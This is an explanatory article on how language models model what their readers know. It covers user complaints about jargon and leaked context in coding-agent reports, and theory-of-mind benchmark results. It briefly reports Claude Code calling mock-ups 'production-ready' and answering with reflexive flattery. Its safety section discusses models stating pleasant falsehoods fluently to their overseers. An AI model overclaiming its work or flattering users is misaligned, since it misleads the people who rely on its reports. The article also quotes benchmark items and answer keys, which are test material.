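# Theory-of-mind failures in large language models: do newer models write worse for readers who lack the context?

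## What does it mean for a language model to know what its reader knows?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, to write documents, and increasingly to do long jobs, such as repairing software, and report the results. Much of this writing is read by an outside reader, someone who never saw the conversation or the work that produced it, such as a manager who receives the summary or a colleague who opens the file a month later.

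In 2026 many users complained that language models write badly for readers who lack the context. They said the text used undefined labels, corrected mistakes the reader never saw, or compressed explanations so much that only someone who had read the whole exchange could follow them. The skill involved is called reader modelling, which means keeping track of what the reader knows and writing accordingly. Psychologists and linguists studied it in people long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

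### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or wants, and to use that knowledge. The name comes from one account of how people do this, in which they hold a rough theory of how beliefs and wishes drive behaviour and use it to infer what someone is thinking from what they do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, mention two rival accounts, that people simulate the other person's decision using their own mind, or that they read mental states more directly from what they can see.

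The best-known test of this ability is the false-belief test, which involves predicting the behaviour of someone who believes something untrue. In Hu and colleagues' version, Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves it under the couch. When Sally comes back, she will look on the table, because that is where she last saw the sandwich. A child who answers "under the couch" has failed to separate their own knowledge from Sally's. Writing for an outside reader requires the same separation, but over many pages and usually without a question to prompt it.

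Hu and colleagues distinguish between a model that gives the answers people give and a model that reaches them by the computation people use. They compare this to multiplication, where a program that looks up products in a table can be right every time without having learned to multiply. Only the output matters to someone reading a document, but the computation matters for predicting whether success on short stories about sandwiches will carry over to a ten-page report, since a model that works like the lookup table would have no answer for cases it hasn't stored.

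### Common ground and audience design

Common ground is what two people both know and know that they share. The second requirement is easy to overlook, but it is the more important one. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) gives the example of a conch shell that he and his son examine together on a beach. Each sees the shell and is aware that the other sees it. Clark calls the scene a "shared basis" and sets three conditions for it. Everyone in the group must have information that the basis exists. The basis must show each of them that the others have that information too. It must also show them the fact in question, which here is that there is a shell between them.

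Two people can hold the same belief while neither has good grounds for treating it as shared. Suppose Clark believes, based on a note he left for his son, that he will be home at six. His son never read that note, but believes the same thing based on a note he left for Clark, who never got it.

Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, imagine two strangers at a party who discover they both teach at the University of Illinois; either can then say "the stadium" and expect the other to know which one. The rest of people's common ground is personal and comes from what they have seen, done or talked about together.

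Speakers rely on common ground in almost every sentence, often through small words. A speaker who says "It was George who bought Julia's car" takes it as given that somebody bought the car, and the new information is that George did. Clark and Haviland, in work from the 1970s that Clark and Bangerter review, described a "given–new contract", under which the speaker should mark as given only what the listener can trace back to something in memory. Listeners can repair small breaches by inference. People took about 200 milliseconds longer to read "The beer was warm" after a sentence about picnic supplies than after one that mentioned beer, presumably because they had to infer that the supplies included beer. But a reader who meets "the corrected figure is 40" without having seen the earlier figure has nothing to infer it from.

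Audience design means fitting wording and detail to what a particular audience knows. Clark and Murphy (1982) point out in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that speakers aim each utterance at particular listeners with particular beliefs at that moment, and do not expect just anyone to understand it.

The classic demonstration is an experiment Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark published in 1987. In each of 32 pairs, a "director" told a "matcher" how to put sixteen postcards of New York landmarks in order. Some pairs had two New Yorkers, some had one and some had none, and the partners did not know this beforehand. New Yorkers could use a name such as "Citicorp Building" with someone who knew the city, but they gave longer descriptions to someone who did not, such as "the building with the slanted roof" for the same tower, as Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Efficient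 Audience Design in LLMs*.

The pairs quickly worked out who knew what. After only two postcards, participants could tell New Yorkers from non-New Yorkers 85 percent of the time. In one exchange that Clark reproduces, the director identifies the tenth card as Citicorp Center, and the matcher asks whether the picture shows the building from its base. The director could tell from this question that the matcher didn't recognize the name and was relying on the photograph.

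A single remark can change how much people explain. A Harvard student with a local accent asked pedestrians in Boston how to get to a nearby department store, and they gave him brief directions. When he added "I'm from out of town", people gave him more landmarks and told him how to recognise the store when he got there.

Another advantage of conversation over writing is that the listener answers back. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran experiments in which people repeatedly described the same abstract drawings to a partner. One description began as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended as "the martini". When the partner said things like "uh-huh" and "which one?", the average description shrank from ten words to two. Speakers who talked into a tape recorder for a future listener did not shorten their descriptions.

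Someone who arrives late won't know what "the martini" refers to. People seem to allow for this, at least some of the time. In a later experiment reviewed by Clark and Bangerter, partners who had needed to tell several shoes apart settled on "the dress shoe" for one of them and mostly kept calling it that when it was the only shoe left. With a new partner, speakers tended to go back to "the shoe", treating the longer label as specific to the first partnership. It is still unclear how much reasoning about minds this takes, and Ryskin and colleagues note that simpler habits of memory and imitation might produce much of the same behaviour.

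### The curse of knowledge

People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know about it, a bias called the "curse of knowledge." Colin Camerer and colleagues tested it in a 1989 experiment that Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) retells. One group of students received information about a set of companies for 1970 to 1979 and predicted how the companies would do in 1980. Another group received the same information along with the actual 1980 results, then earned money for accurately estimating the first group's predictions. To do well, they only had to set aside the 1980 results, and they partly succeeded. The experimenters found that market forces reduced the curse by about 50 percent.

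People show this bias even though they are fairly good at judging what others know. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss that Clark describes, Columbia University students looked at pictures of fifteen public figures and rated how recognisable each would be to their fellow students. The ratings correlated with actual recognition at 0.95. Yet the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of them, thought him much more recognisable than the rest did. A model that assumes its readers know too much is therefore making a mistake that people make too, so it is fair to compare its writing with what a knowledgeable person would have written from the same material, which may also be hard to read.

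### How a chat model produces text

A chat model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it processes all the text available to it, computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one and adds it to the end. The available text, called the context, includes the instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier messages, the contents of any files or web pages the model has opened, and any reasoning it has written before answering. An operation called attention sets how much each earlier token affects the next one.

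The context is also, for most purposes, the model's only memory of the conversation. When Ryskin and colleagues ran experiments with several turns, they had to include the full text of the earlier prompts and replies in each new prompt so that the model's reply could depend on them. A bug in a coding tool from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed part of this record by repeatedly dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

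The model learns to continue text in two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of human writing and adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Most of that text was written for an audience. Textbooks explain their terms and messages between close colleagues don't, so a model that predicts both well must learn something about the difference. The developer then trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. A person, an ordinary program or another model scores the outputs, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The difficulties of a reader who lacks the context affect this training only to the extent that they affect the score.

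The context and the reader's knowledge are therefore different sets, and neither contains the other. Suppose a user asks a model to find out why a program crashes. The model opens forty files, tries three repairs, starts calling one of them "the cache fix" in its own reasoning, and writes a report. All of this is in the context, but the user has seen only the request and perhaps a few progress messages. The user's manager, who gets the report next, hasn't seen even those. But both probably know which customer complained and what the program is for, and the context may include neither fact.

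A model can use everything in its context, but the reader's knowledge usually isn't written down anywhere. For example, a user may ask for "a summary for the team" without saying what the team has read. The model has to infer that from limited cues, as the Boston pedestrians did, and it normally has to finish the text before anyone can ask "which one?" If the reader is the user, the model is often right to treat the earlier messages as common ground. That assumption fails when the text is passed on to someone else, and even the user may never have looked at the files or reasoning in the context.

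### Three claims that need different evidence

People who complain about this kind of writing often make three claims at once: that models fail to model their readers, that newer models fail more than older ones, and that they fail because they lack the ability rather than because they don't use it.

Examples are enough to show that failures happen. In June 2026, slhck.info (2026), a personal website, described a document that Claude had edited. Claude had written the body as a refutation of material the document never explained, with passages that began "What holds up" and "What was wrong". The site's author had the impression that the model's private reasoning had spilled over into the text meant for the reader. That explanation is a guess, but the failure is clear. Finding out how common such failures are would require counting them across many texts, with readers who lack the context.

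A decline is harder to show because it requires comparing model versions on the same task with the same kind of reader. The number of complaints is a poor substitute, because as people give models longer jobs, the context grows and the reader knows a smaller share of it. The writing could therefore get harder to follow even if the models' skill hadn't changed.

Some evidence for a lack of ability comes from a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues. Two older models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, could track what characters in a social scene believed but struggled to choose suitable actions based on those beliefs. The models that Ryskin and colleagues tested did show signs of the ability in their writing, as they generally wrote longer descriptions of city landmarks for a user who claimed never to have been abroad. To test whether a model lacks the ability or isn't using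 it, one could give it the same material twice and state what the reader knows only the second time. If only the second text is clear to that reader, the model had the ability but didn't use it the first time. If both are unclear, a missing ability is more likely, though the instruction may have been a bad one.

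## What do these failures look like in practice?

Most of the examples people posted in 2026 come from programmers who use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, edit code and run programs, sometimes for hours. As it works, it writes plans, code comments, descriptions of each change and reports to its user, and other people read much of this later.

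Users nicknamed the resulting style Claudish. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that it uses compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", to describe fairly complicated relationships very concisely. Deng's translator for it drew more than a million views on X. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026) that an Anthropic engineer acknowledged the problem in September and said that a newer model, Opus 5.5, strikes a better balance. The nickname is too narrow, because users report some of the same failures from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

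All of this evidence is anecdotal. On 6 July 2026 someone complained on a Reddit forum for Claude users that Claude "invents concepts without defining them and bakes them into specs and plans". The post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day, according to *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, mcp.directory's guide to fixing the problem. Many heavy users evidently recognised the complaint. But people rarely post about reports they understood easily, so the thread can't show how common the failures are or whether they are increasing.

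### Assumed context

One user reviewed their own coding sessions and found phrases such as "3-submission backtest budget", "end-of-episode parallelization" and "deception-affordance example". The first phrase is ambiguous even to a reader who knows that a backtest is a trial of a method on past data. It could mean a limit of three submissions for backtesting, a limit on the number of backtests per submission or, as another person guessed, a quota that rolls over the last three submissions.

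The user was present for the whole session but still had to ask what each phrase meant. Claude may have coined the phrases while reading files or reasoning, in text the user never looked at. Other users say Claude brings up topics as though they had already discussed them, and some suspect that Claude had discussed them with itself or another agent. The user who collected the phrases suspects that models learned the habit from graders (the people or programs that score their outputs in training) that see the whole conversation.

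Abbreviations cause the same trouble. A programmer in the Reddit thread had the term "initialVerification" in an application, and Claude started writing "IV" everywhere. The programmer asked, "Intravenous? Roman 4?" and then wrote an automatic check to reject such terms. Another user complained of code comments that cite a section of a private notes file. The file never reaches the shared copy of the code, so even an accurate citation is useless to everyone else.

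Some commenters replied that much of this vocabulary is ordinary engineering slang. Long before Claude existed, programmers used "footgun" to mean a feature that makes it easy to hurt oneself by accident. The objection is fair, and mcp.directory judges a term by whether the reader can be expected to know it already. Deng found that many Claudish words were unfamiliar terms from established technical fields, and notes that Claude can draw on the terminology of many communities at once, which an individual may not be able to do. As a result, hardly any readers may know all the terms in a paragraph, even if every term is real.

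Writing more doesn't necessarily help. Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), an issue of a programmer's newsletter, praises the description "Bumped dependencies", which programmers understand to mean that someone updated the packages a program relies on. Its bad version begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices" and later mentions "transitive dependencies". The extra words don't explain what a dependency is, and they add little for readers who already know.

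### Leaked history

Context leakage happens when a text contains traces of context that its reader can't or shouldn't use. A user editing a document with a model noticed a mistake in the analysis and asked for a correction. The model wrote something like "the result is 10, not 5" and explained that the earlier calculation had counted something twice. The user saw this more than once, with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, a model new in June 2026. A new reader needs only the 10, and may wonder who proposed the 5 or whether a version with that number is still circulating.

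The same user found an example in a docstring, which is a description at the top of a piece of code for the people who will use it. The old docstring had a warning that only the first step of a procedure worked so far. The new one began "All 8 steps run end-to-end". People normally expect every step to run, so the emphasis makes sense only to someone who remembers the warning.

A whole report can also assume context that its reader lacks. slhck.info describes a person reviewing the first version of a report and asking Claude for a second version with corrections. One heading, with letters in place of the details, was "Thing Y is real, but the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". A new reader doesn't know what was stated before. The corrected heading was "We found Y and the Lever is Z". Claude also labelled findings "Revised", "Retracted" or "Replaced", and put a table called "What Changed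 in v3" at the front.

The person who reviewed the earlier version might want that table. Programmers need such histories too, and they keep them in commit messages, which are short notes stored with each change to the code. The history becomes a problem when it ends up in the text that everybody reads. One user's instructions to a coding agent include a good test, which is whether a comment would still be true and useful in a year to someone who never saw the change.

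### Compression

The sentence "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link" made the slhck.info author change Claude's default instructions. The essay describes this layer of Claudish as compressed half-sentences in which nouns serve as adjectives. English lets a writer put one noun in front of another without stating how they are related, which works for "coffee cup" because everyone knows the relation. Another user reported that Fable had written "this is a latent-drift API-shape wrinkle" (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). The reader has to guess whether the drift caused the wrinkle or is the wrinkle itself.

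Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks long tasks make this worse. In a post from 10 June 2026 (Blockchain.News, *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks*, 2026), he described a report that Fable wrote after nine hours of work. He thought the many agents involved had reinforced one another's wording until they had a dialect of their own. The report made sense, but reading it took far too much effort, "like reading Shakespearian English", and he advised users to ask for plain English. Long runs were part of Fable's appeal, and *what it feels like to work with mythos*, in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the model working for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long.

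slhck.info also reports more Claudish when Claude had spent longer reasoning or using tools, but it appeared in first replies too, so a long session can't be the only cause. After nine hours, the user also knows a smaller share of the context, which would make even a plainly worded report harder to follow.

### Shifting names

A model may call the same file "the report" in one line and "the document" or "the deliverable" in the next. When a user asked about "the report", the model replied that it was "shorthand I've been using for a specific, real deliverable". Readers of technical writing tend to assume that a new name means a new thing. Unlike the model, the partners who settled on "the dress shoe" mostly kept to that name.

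One programmer complained that Claude ignores names that already exist in the code and prefers newer, vaguer ones that first appeared in a plan. The new names then spread from the plan into the code and its comments, so anyone who searches the code for the original name will miss the places where Claude used the new one.

### One passage in full

slhck.info reproduces a reply of two or three lines that Claude gave after a single turn, apparently about a system that monitors a network. The left column holds the whole passage, in order.

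| What Claude wrote | What an outside reader would have to know |
|---|---|
| "This is a real fleet-storm collapse." | What the fleet consists of and what a storm is. "Collapse" could mean that the fleet broke down, or that many alerts should merge into one. "Real" suggests that somebody had doubted it. |
| "When most of the fleet degrades together across many subjects in one cycle," | What the fleet does, what counts as a subject and how long a cycle lasts. |
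| "emit one 'fleet-wide / likely measurement-side' incident instead of N." | That an incident is a kind of alert, what N counts, and that "measurement-side" puts the fault in the measuring equipment. |
| "This is also the principled fix for the flappy network_wide category," | That the system already has a category with this name, that it keeps switching on and off, and perhaps that someone had suggested a cruder fix. |
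| "and it's exactly the co-located-demo case." | Which demonstration this was and what went wrong in it. |

The user presumably knew what the fleet was. A colleague who received the passage in an email would not, and might need something like this:

> When most of our measuring devices report problems with many different targets in the same round of measurements, the fault probably lies with the devices, not the targets. The system should then raise a single "probable measurement fault" alert instead of a separate alert for each target. This would also stop the existing "network-wide" alert from switching on and off, and would have prevented the flood of alerts in our demonstration, where all the devices were in one place.

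The rewrite is about twice as long, and parts of it are guesses. The original doesn't establish that the devices take measurements in rounds, or that the demonstration produced a flood of alerts. An outsider can improve the grammar of such a passage but can't supply the missing facts. Claude had the conversation in its context, so it was in a much better position to include them.

### Tics of style

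Users complain just as loudly about habits that have little to do with what the reader knows. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, traces the history of two of them. In July 2025 Claude Code asked a user whether it should delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code answered "You're absolutely right!" The user hadn't made a claim that could be right, but the reply wouldn't have confused anyone. The most common complaint of 2026 was about "load-bearing", a builder's term for a wall that holds up part of a house. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in text from Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in text from Opus 4.7. Jadhav considers one person's count weak evidence of a 24-fold rise, but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to show that there was a jump.

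One way to tell a tic from a failure of reader modelling is to imagine a reader who has seen the entire context. That reader would still be tired of "load-bearing", so its overuse is a tic. But they would know where the 5 in "10, not 5" came from, so that phrase is a failure to model readers who lack the context.

Claude also tends to write about abstractions as if they could act. A user who collected examples from conversations with Fable quotes "The files argue back, the talk doesn't", and translates it as "written files can contradict a live discussion". Another example, "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you", means that the prompt may be out of date and that the stored files are more reliable. According to the user, Claude takes a fixed relation between two things, such as one being evidence about the other, and describes it as something one of them does, so that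 a set of tests, for example, becomes a witness. Ordinary English does this too, as in "five dollars will buy you a ticket", but much less often. The user suggests that the habit may be a form of compression, since the literal translations are much longer.

Such sentences can annoy people but still be understood, because anyone who knows what the prompt and the disk are can usually work out the claim. They may take effort to read, though. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) lists inanimate subjects among the constructions that leading models overuse and that are known to be harder to process. A few of the user's examples, however, do depend on the conversation. "The run day speaks first" apparently meant that one task took priority over the others, which nobody could guess from the sentence alone.

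Another borderline case is the formula "It's not X, it's Y", which slhck.info lists among Claude's stock phrases. An outside reader can't tell whether the model is rejecting an idea nobody suggested, which would be a tic, or one that somebody suggested when the reader wasn't there, which would be leaked history.

Jadhav sorts the tics using the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for cooperative conversation: give as much information as necessary and no more, claim only what you have grounds for, be relevant, and be clear. "You're absolutely right!" breaks the first. Claude Code broke the second when it described user-interface mock-ups as "production-ready", which is worse than a tic because someone might believe it. Jadhav thinks relevance is the only maxim Claude seems to keep. Leaked history is a counterexample, since a mention of a withdrawn figure concerns the right document but is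 useless to a reader who never saw the figure.

### Who is harmed

The user usually loses time first. One user reported spending five minutes reading a page about what Claude had done, often to find that a simple sentence would have been enough. Another cancelled a subscription because the newer models' plans took so much rereading. Users can ask Claude what it meant, but their teammates often can't. According to mcp.directory, a plan saved alongside the code also becomes material for later Claude sessions, which treat it as fact.

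In Normcore Tech, a writer reports that they can still read code but can no longer follow many of the titles and descriptions of pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code. A programmer who handles bug reports for a coding tool called Pi complained in May 2026 that people observe a real problem, hand it to a model, and submit a rewritten version full of confident guesses about the cause. The programmer wanted the details that the sender knows and the recipient doesn't: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error message.

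Deng says that Claudish is surprisingly difficult for people who haven't spent much time with coding agents, and sees practical benefits in learning to read it. Some people in the technology industry have started to speak it, including Deng, who now notices phrases like "byte-identical" in their own speech. Learning the dialect may suit someone who works with agents all day, but a customer who receives one report a month has little reason to do so.

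Readers who can't follow the reasoning may also have to judge a document by its appearance. According to slhck.info, the polished web pages Claude produces seem to make their content look more credible than it is.

Context leakage can do harm even when the reader understands every word. One user describes a hypothetical case in which Claude asks whether a company should replace a vendor, and a manager answers that the vendor is critical and the company is already negotiating a better price. Claude then puts a note about this next to the vendor's cost in a spreadsheet. If nobody removes the note before the company sends the spreadsheet to the vendor, the vendor learns that the company depends on it.

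### Why unclear reports matter for AI safety

People often supervise an AI system by reading what it writes about its own work. The user who collected the phrase "3-submission backtest budget" based an argument about AI safety on this fact. The user first distinguished two reasons a report might mislead someone. The model may lack articulacy, the ability to communicate precisely and readably, or truthfulness, the tendency to report accurately what it found and to check when it isn't sure.

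The argument for articulacy is that as AI systems take on work that people struggle to follow, people will need some systems to explain what other systems do, and they can only act on explanations they understand. Clear reports would also let people stay involved for longer. In this account, people hand a field of work over to AI once human oversight becomes the bottleneck, and good explanations delay this by saving the overseers' time.

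The remaining claim is that better writing makes a misleading report much stronger evidence that the model was untruthful. Suppose 100 reports mislead their readers, 90 because the model worded them badly and 10 because it misrepresented its work. If a supervisor finds one of them, there is a one in ten chance that the model misrepresented its work. If better writing fixes 80 of the badly worded reports, only 20 misleading ones are left, and the chance rises to one in two, even though the model is no more honest than before.

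One reader replied that a fluent falsehood also reads as clear. When the truth is unwelcome, a model can state a more pleasant falsehood just as well as the truth. A test that scores only clarity can't distinguish the two, and may reward whichever one people find easier to accept. This could undermine the calculation above, which assumes that the number of misrepresentations stays at 10 and that they remain as easy to catch. If training for clarity also made them more convincing, the supervisor would catch fewer and might wrongly conclude that there were fewer to catch. Part of this objection is already in the original argument, which includes superhuman persuasion among the reasons not to pursue articulacy.

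The claim about oversight is stronger, because clear writing makes a false report easier to expose if someone has access to the record and takes the time to check it. A supervisor can compare "All the tests passed" with the test record, but to check "latent-drift API-shape wrinkle", they would first have to find out what to look for.

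## Have newer models improved on theory-of-mind tests?

Newer models score higher on theory-of-mind tests, and on some tests enormously higher. Scores should have fallen if newer models wrote worse because they had become worse at working out what other people know. But in almost all of these tests, the model answers a direct question about what somebody knows or will do, and it gets no such question when writing a report.

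### How FANToM works

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is the test that comes closest to the situation of an outside reader. It is built from 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. In one of them, Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Then Kailey comes back and the conversation continues. The model's input is the whole conversation, including the dog's breed, which Kailey doesn't know.

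The testers then ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once as an open question and once with two options. They also ask who could correctly answer a question about the breed. Finally, they reveal the breed and ask who knows it. For both of these last questions, the model has to list names and also answer yes or no for each person. The correct lists include Linda, David and Sally but not Kailey. A model that says Kailey thinks the dog is a golden retriever has used information that Kailey doesn't have. The wrong options share many words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose them.

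The strict "All" score counts a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly, apart from the open question about belief. Anyone who has understood that Kailey was out of the room should get all of these questions right. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it picks the correct option but then lists Kailey among those who know the breed.

### The 2026 rerun

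GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3 percent. A 2026 rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 percent. People score 87.5 percent.

The strict score magnifies differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of five questions right 66 percent of the time will get all five right only about 12 percent of the time, while one at 92 percent per question will do so about 66 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that GPT-4 already got most individual questions right.

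The human score of 87.5 percent is imprecise because it comes from only 32 sets, answered by computer science graduate students. They got 28 sets right, and each set is worth about three percentage points. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did. By the same rough arithmetic, their score could have been as low as 80 percent with all five questions. People probably still outscore the models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

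The rerun also changed the grading. The original used simple text-matching rules and a numerical measure of how similar an answer was to each option. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which should be better at judging free text. The 12.3 comes from the old grading, so the new grader may explain some of the rise, though it seems unlikely to explain 55 points. The test has been public since 2023, so newer models may also have scored higher because they saw it during training. But practice with the format wasn't enough for at least one small model. Kim and colleagues trained it on FANToM conversations, and it beat people on individual question types but still fell well short of them when it had to get several types right together.

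The models still made two kinds of mistake. In one conversation, Josue says that volunteer work in an Ecuadorian village changed what matters to him, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he knew the story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group. A model that makes this mistake while writing will refer to things its reader never saw.

GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake by underestimating what people knew. In one example, Tatianna joins a conversation with Jada and Cash and talks about using her own difficulties to help others. Cash hears all of it, but GPT-5.5 was too cautious about counting Cash as knowing what Tatianna had said, because nobody stated explicitly that Cash had taken it in. Models that required this confirmation left people off the lists fairly consistently. A writer with this habit would explain too much, which isn't the main complaint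 about Claudish.

Some of the apparent mistakes come from errors in the test. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, then Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is a reasonable reading. Human checkers removed about 8.6 percent of the question sets before publication, but they evidently missed some faulty ones. A perfect model might therefore score less than 100.

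### Reasoning before answering

Much of the improvement seems to have come with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces strict FANToM scores from a 2025 comparison. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning step, scored 11.1, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, scored 44.4 and 37.9. Reasoning wasn't sufficient, though, since o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, never scored above 1.9.

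De Haan and colleagues also gave several models tests that they and others had used in 2023, including false-belief stories and stories involving sarcasm, white lies and double bluffs. Most scores were at or near the maximum, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake. But there were few stories, and the false-belief test is so famous that a model could pass it by recognising it.

To guard against this, they wrote fourteen new stories based on those of the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who showed in 2023 that small changes to a familiar story made GPT-3 fail. One change is to make a container transparent, so that anyone can see inside. Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen stories with reasoning on, but lost marks on six of those ten with it off.

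No model fully solved the other four stories, in which a character can see the object after all. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves, and Adu comes home. Adu should see the flower on the suitcase because it is in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the solution requires picturing the scene. Claude's remark suggests that it simply recognised a famous puzzle and gave the usual answer. The researchers reject this as an explanation for the scores in general because it wouldn't explain why models have improved on other kinds of story, but it could still explain this failure.

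They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability. They rely partly on a 2025 study of other tasks, which found that reasoning training mostly helps a model more often reach solutions that it sometimes reached before that training. The comparison with Claude is weaker evidence, because turning reasoning off doesn't undo Claude's training. If this conclusion is right, older models failed in large part because they didn't use an ability they had.

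Scores also depend on how hard someone looks for failures. ExploreToM (Sclar et al., 2024) used a search program to build stories that would be difficult for a particular model. Accuracy fell as low as 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Both models therefore had serious weaknesses, but these figures don't measure how often they would fail on ordinary stories. Training a model on the generated stories also raised its score on an older theory-of-mind test by 27 points, so a better score may partly reflect more practice with such puzzles. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B are now more than two years old, and most of the gains from reasoning came after them.

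### False beliefs and true ones

A good writer explains what the reader missed and leaves out what the reader already knows. Most attention has gone to false-belief stories, where the character missed something. In a true-belief story, the character sees an object being moved and knows where it is. A model that always answers as if the character doesn't know will pass false-belief tests and fail true-belief ones.

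o3-mini did almost exactly this on a reworded version of another test, according to scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 62.5 to 99.5 percent on false beliefs but fell from 65.5 to 28.5 percent on true beliefs, leaving its average at 64 percent. The larger o1 didn't show this trade-off. Its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37 to 49 percent with more reasoning, which is still low.

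In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) looked for the cause in 17 models whose weights anyone can download. They used twelve stories, each in sixteen versions. In each story, a character puts an object in one place and someone else moves it, either while the character is watching or while the character is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the…" or "John goes to get the book from the…", and the researchers checked which location the model gave a higher probability as the next word. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true.

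The word "thinks" strongly affected the results. One model tested was OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, after pretraining but before it was trained as an assistant. When the character had watched the object being moved, the model chose the right place 89.6 percent of the time after "goes to get", but only 18.8 percent after "thinks". When the character had been away, "thinks" raised the model's accuracy from 54.2 to 93.8 percent. This is probably because people who say "Alex thinks the shop is open" often suspect that it isn't, since otherwise they would say that Alex knows. A model that learns this pattern will answer as if the belief is false whenever "thinks" appears, even if the story shows that the belief is true.

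Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested this in a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on the "thinks" and "goes" versions, and added or subtracted it while the model read other stories. Adding it to the "goes" versions made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, so the word "thinks" seems to cause part of the effect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in people, and its size was within the range for models.

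Among the 17 models, training to follow instructions raised overall accuracy and made the models depend somewhat less on the word "thinks". Training to reason also raised overall accuracy, but it made them depend more on that word. This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning makes models more robust. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering, while De Haan and colleagues let them do so, which is closer to how people use them.

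Trott and colleagues ran the same stories on 41 open models and found that only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, and the average was 56.4 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The 613 people tested, who each read one story, were right 82.7 percent of the time. Size was the only property that predicted accuracy, and a model ten times larger tended to score about 8 points higher. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a reliable difference. This is good evidence that scale helps, but weak evidence about the models people complained about in 2026, since most of the 41 were small and all came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

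### Beliefs that change

During a long job, each progress message changes what the user believes. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of such changes. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day bookings are possible. Ben, the manager, tells Alex that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The researchers had one language model play both roles, each with private thoughts the other couldn't see, and planned in advance when each belief would change.

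Six models then answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. They were right 63.9 percent of the time about what a character believed after the change, but only 27.7 percent of the time about what the character had believed before it. On the earlier belief, the two smallest Llama models scored 12.1 and 15.6 percent, well below chance, so they must have tended to pick a wrong answer, presumably the new belief. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 40.9 percent. Yet the models could usually identify when the change had happened.

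Someone revising a report needs this skill to explain the changes to people who read the first version. But all six models were fairly weak even by 2025 standards, and none was a reasoning model. The conversations were also artificial, and other language models did the quality checks. A current model might do much better, particularly if it can reread the conversation before answering.

### Knowing and using

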